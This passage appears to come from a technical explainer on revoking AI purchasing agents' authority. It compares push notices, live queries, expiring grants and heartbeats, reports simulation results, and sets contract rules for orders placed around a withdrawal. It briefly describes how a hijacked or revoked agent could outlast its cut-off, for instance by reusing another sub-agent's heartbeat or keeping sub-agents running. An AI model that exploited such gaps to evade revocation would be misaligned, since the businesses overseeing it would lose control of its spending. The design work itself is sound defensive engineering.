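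Clocks must roughly agree. If the supplier's clock runs 30 seconds slow, the 40 seconds become 70, and a larger error breaks the guarantee. If the clock runs fast, the supplier rejects honest agents. Deep hierarchies need a heartbeat check at every level, because a hijacked agent in the middle could otherwise keep its sub-agents running after its parent had stopped.

Cutting off a single sub-agent looks less secure than stopping them all. In Deochake's method, the parent stops sending heartbeats to that sub-agent. But all of a parent's sub-agents receive the same heartbeat, which doesn't identify its recipient, so the excluded sub-agent could continue by using a copy from another sub-agent.

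This would be a serious flaw in a registry that sent heartbeats to operators, because a suspended operator would need only one accomplice among thousands. The registry would have to sign a separate heartbeat for each operator. For 10,000 operators, that is 1,000 signatures a second, which would take about 5% of one processor's time at Deochake's measured speed. The result would be much like a stapled status statement that expires after 40 seconds.

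#### When an honest parent loses its connection

A supplier can't distinguish a parent agent that has stopped from one with a broken connection. If the purchasing agent's heartbeats don't arrive for 40 seconds, its sub-agents stop working even if nobody has revoked anything. Occasional losses matter little because a sub-agent can miss several heartbeats in a row and keep working. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, suppliers wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Sending each heartbeat by two routes cut this to 0.01%.

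For longer interruptions, the parent can sign heartbeats in advance. With ten minutes' worth, the ordering agent could keep working through a ten-minute outage, but it could also place about $667 of orders in the ten minutes after its parent's shutdown. A manufacturer whose production line would stop without parts might accept that risk. The shorter limit is safer for an agent that makes instant payments.

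### Comparing four designs

| Design | Delay at the supplier | If the connection fails | Evidence that revocation worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push notice | Seconds if it arrives; no limit if it doesn't | Orders continue | Proof of delivery, unless gateways also send receipts |
| Live query | Until the next order | Orders stop, if the supplier refuses without an answer | A signed answer for each order |
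| Expiring grant | Up to its lifetime; $4,000 of orders for an hour | Orders continue until it expires | The expiry time, but no record of a revocation |
| Heartbeat | Up to 40 seconds, or $44 of orders, plus clock error | Sub-agents stop within about 40 seconds | The age of the last heartbeat, but no record of a revocation |

Liu and colleagues compared ten revocation variants in a simulation with 1,000 gateways, 20% of which could not receive notices directly. Push notices with retries reached only the other 80%. When gateways used live queries and refused requests if they got no answer, they turned away 20% of legitimate requests and used 600 messages per gateway. Expiring grants and heartbeats failed because they left no record that a revocation had happened, and heartbeats also used too many messages.

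The designs that met all the requirements either had gateways regularly read a signed public log or combined push notices with a second delivery route. Gateways using push notices wrongly allowed an average of 0.9 calls each on outdated permissions, compared with 50.5 for those using the log. But when half the gateways were cut off, the push design needed 9.5 messages per gateway, exceeding the preset limit of 8.1, while the log design stayed at 6.

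These results depend heavily on the requirements. A supplier that cares more about losses than records might prefer heartbeats, and 9.5 short messages would be almost no burden. The simulation modelled the main behaviour of each design and didn't run the actual products.

For the parts supplier, a push notice combined with a grant that expires after five minutes would work well. The notice usually stops orders within seconds, and expiry limits the loss to about $333 if the notice is lost. Receipts from each of the supplier's order systems would then show the registry whether the notice or the expiry had stopped the orders.

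### A supplier that nobody can reach

No protocol can inform a party it cannot reach. Suppose a storm cuts off the supplier's warehouse at 08:59, a minute before the withdrawal. The warehouse receives no messages, just as it would if the mandate were still valid, so its software must treat the two cases alike. If its stored permission has no end date, the warehouse may keep filling the ordering agent's orders until the line is repaired.

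Only expiry limits this error. If a permission expires at 09:04, the orders stop then, whether or not anyone has revoked it, so an honest manufacturer also loses its orders for the rest of the outage. Heartbeats are a form of expiry. So is checking the permission live before each order and refusing the order if no answer comes, since the permission then lasts for only one order. A longer lifetime keeps honest trade going but lets a revoked agent take more, and better engineering can't remove that tradeoff.

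Expiry also helps with unknown counterparties. A C5 verdict covers only listed gateways over a set period. If the ordering agent has also been buying from an unlisted supplier, nobody will send that supplier a notice or ask it for a receipt, but a grant that expired at 09:04 is useless there too.

### Orders that the supplier has already accepted

After a revocation, AEGIS requires the system to deny requests it has received but not carried out, and to reconsider those waiting for approval. Completed actions stand, and the record shows that they came before the revocation. Singla's draft is stricter about multi-step jobs. A registry that revokes an agent must treat the agent's unfinished steps as failed and, where applicable, start measures to compensate for them.

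For the manufacturer's withdrawn mandate, a contract could apply these rules as follows:

| The order at or after nine on Tuesday | Result |
|---|---|
| The ordering agent has prepared it but not sent it | The agent must not send it |
| The supplier has received it but not accepted it | The supplier checks again and refuses |
| The supplier accepted it at 08:50 and has not shipped | It stands, unless both sides agree to cancel |
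| The supplier has shipped it | It stands, and any return is a separate matter |
| The supplier accepts it at 09:04, relying on a "good" status that is still valid | It stands, and the manufacturer pays |
| The supplier accepts it at 09:10, after the status has expired | The supplier bears the loss |

The manufacturer should pay for the 09:04 order because the supplier did everything the contract required. The manufacturer's risk is small if the contract limits the delays. If the registry has one minute to publish and a status expires after five minutes, the manufacturer would normally owe for at most two orders, or $400. If the registry took an hour to publish, the manufacturer should be able to recover the extra $4,000 or so from the registry.

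A different rule should apply when a key is stolen, because the manufacturer never wanted what the thief ordered. The operator was responsible for guarding the key, so it should normally compensate a supplier that checked properly, using its bond or insurance if necessary. If the operator's own agent misbehaved within its mandate, the manufacturer should pay the supplier and then claim the money back from the operator it chose.

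These rules give the supplier a reason to backdate its acceptance of an order. In Zhu and Wang's scheme, the receiving system gives a signed receipt for each action it accepted before its fence went up. The receipt proves the order of events only if the system's log has not been falsified. The supplier should therefore send the manufacturer a signed acceptance immediately, and the manufacturer could dispute one that arrived at 11:00 but was timestamped 08:59.

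Cancelling an unshipped order is often cheaper than arguing over it, but the revoked agents can't cancel because they lost that authority along with the authority to buy. The lorry will still arrive, and the supplier may still be holding reserved stock. Zhu and Wang treat such repairs as separate work that needs its own authorisation. Before withdrawing the old mandate, the manufacturer should give a member of staff or another agent one that covers only cancellations and returns.
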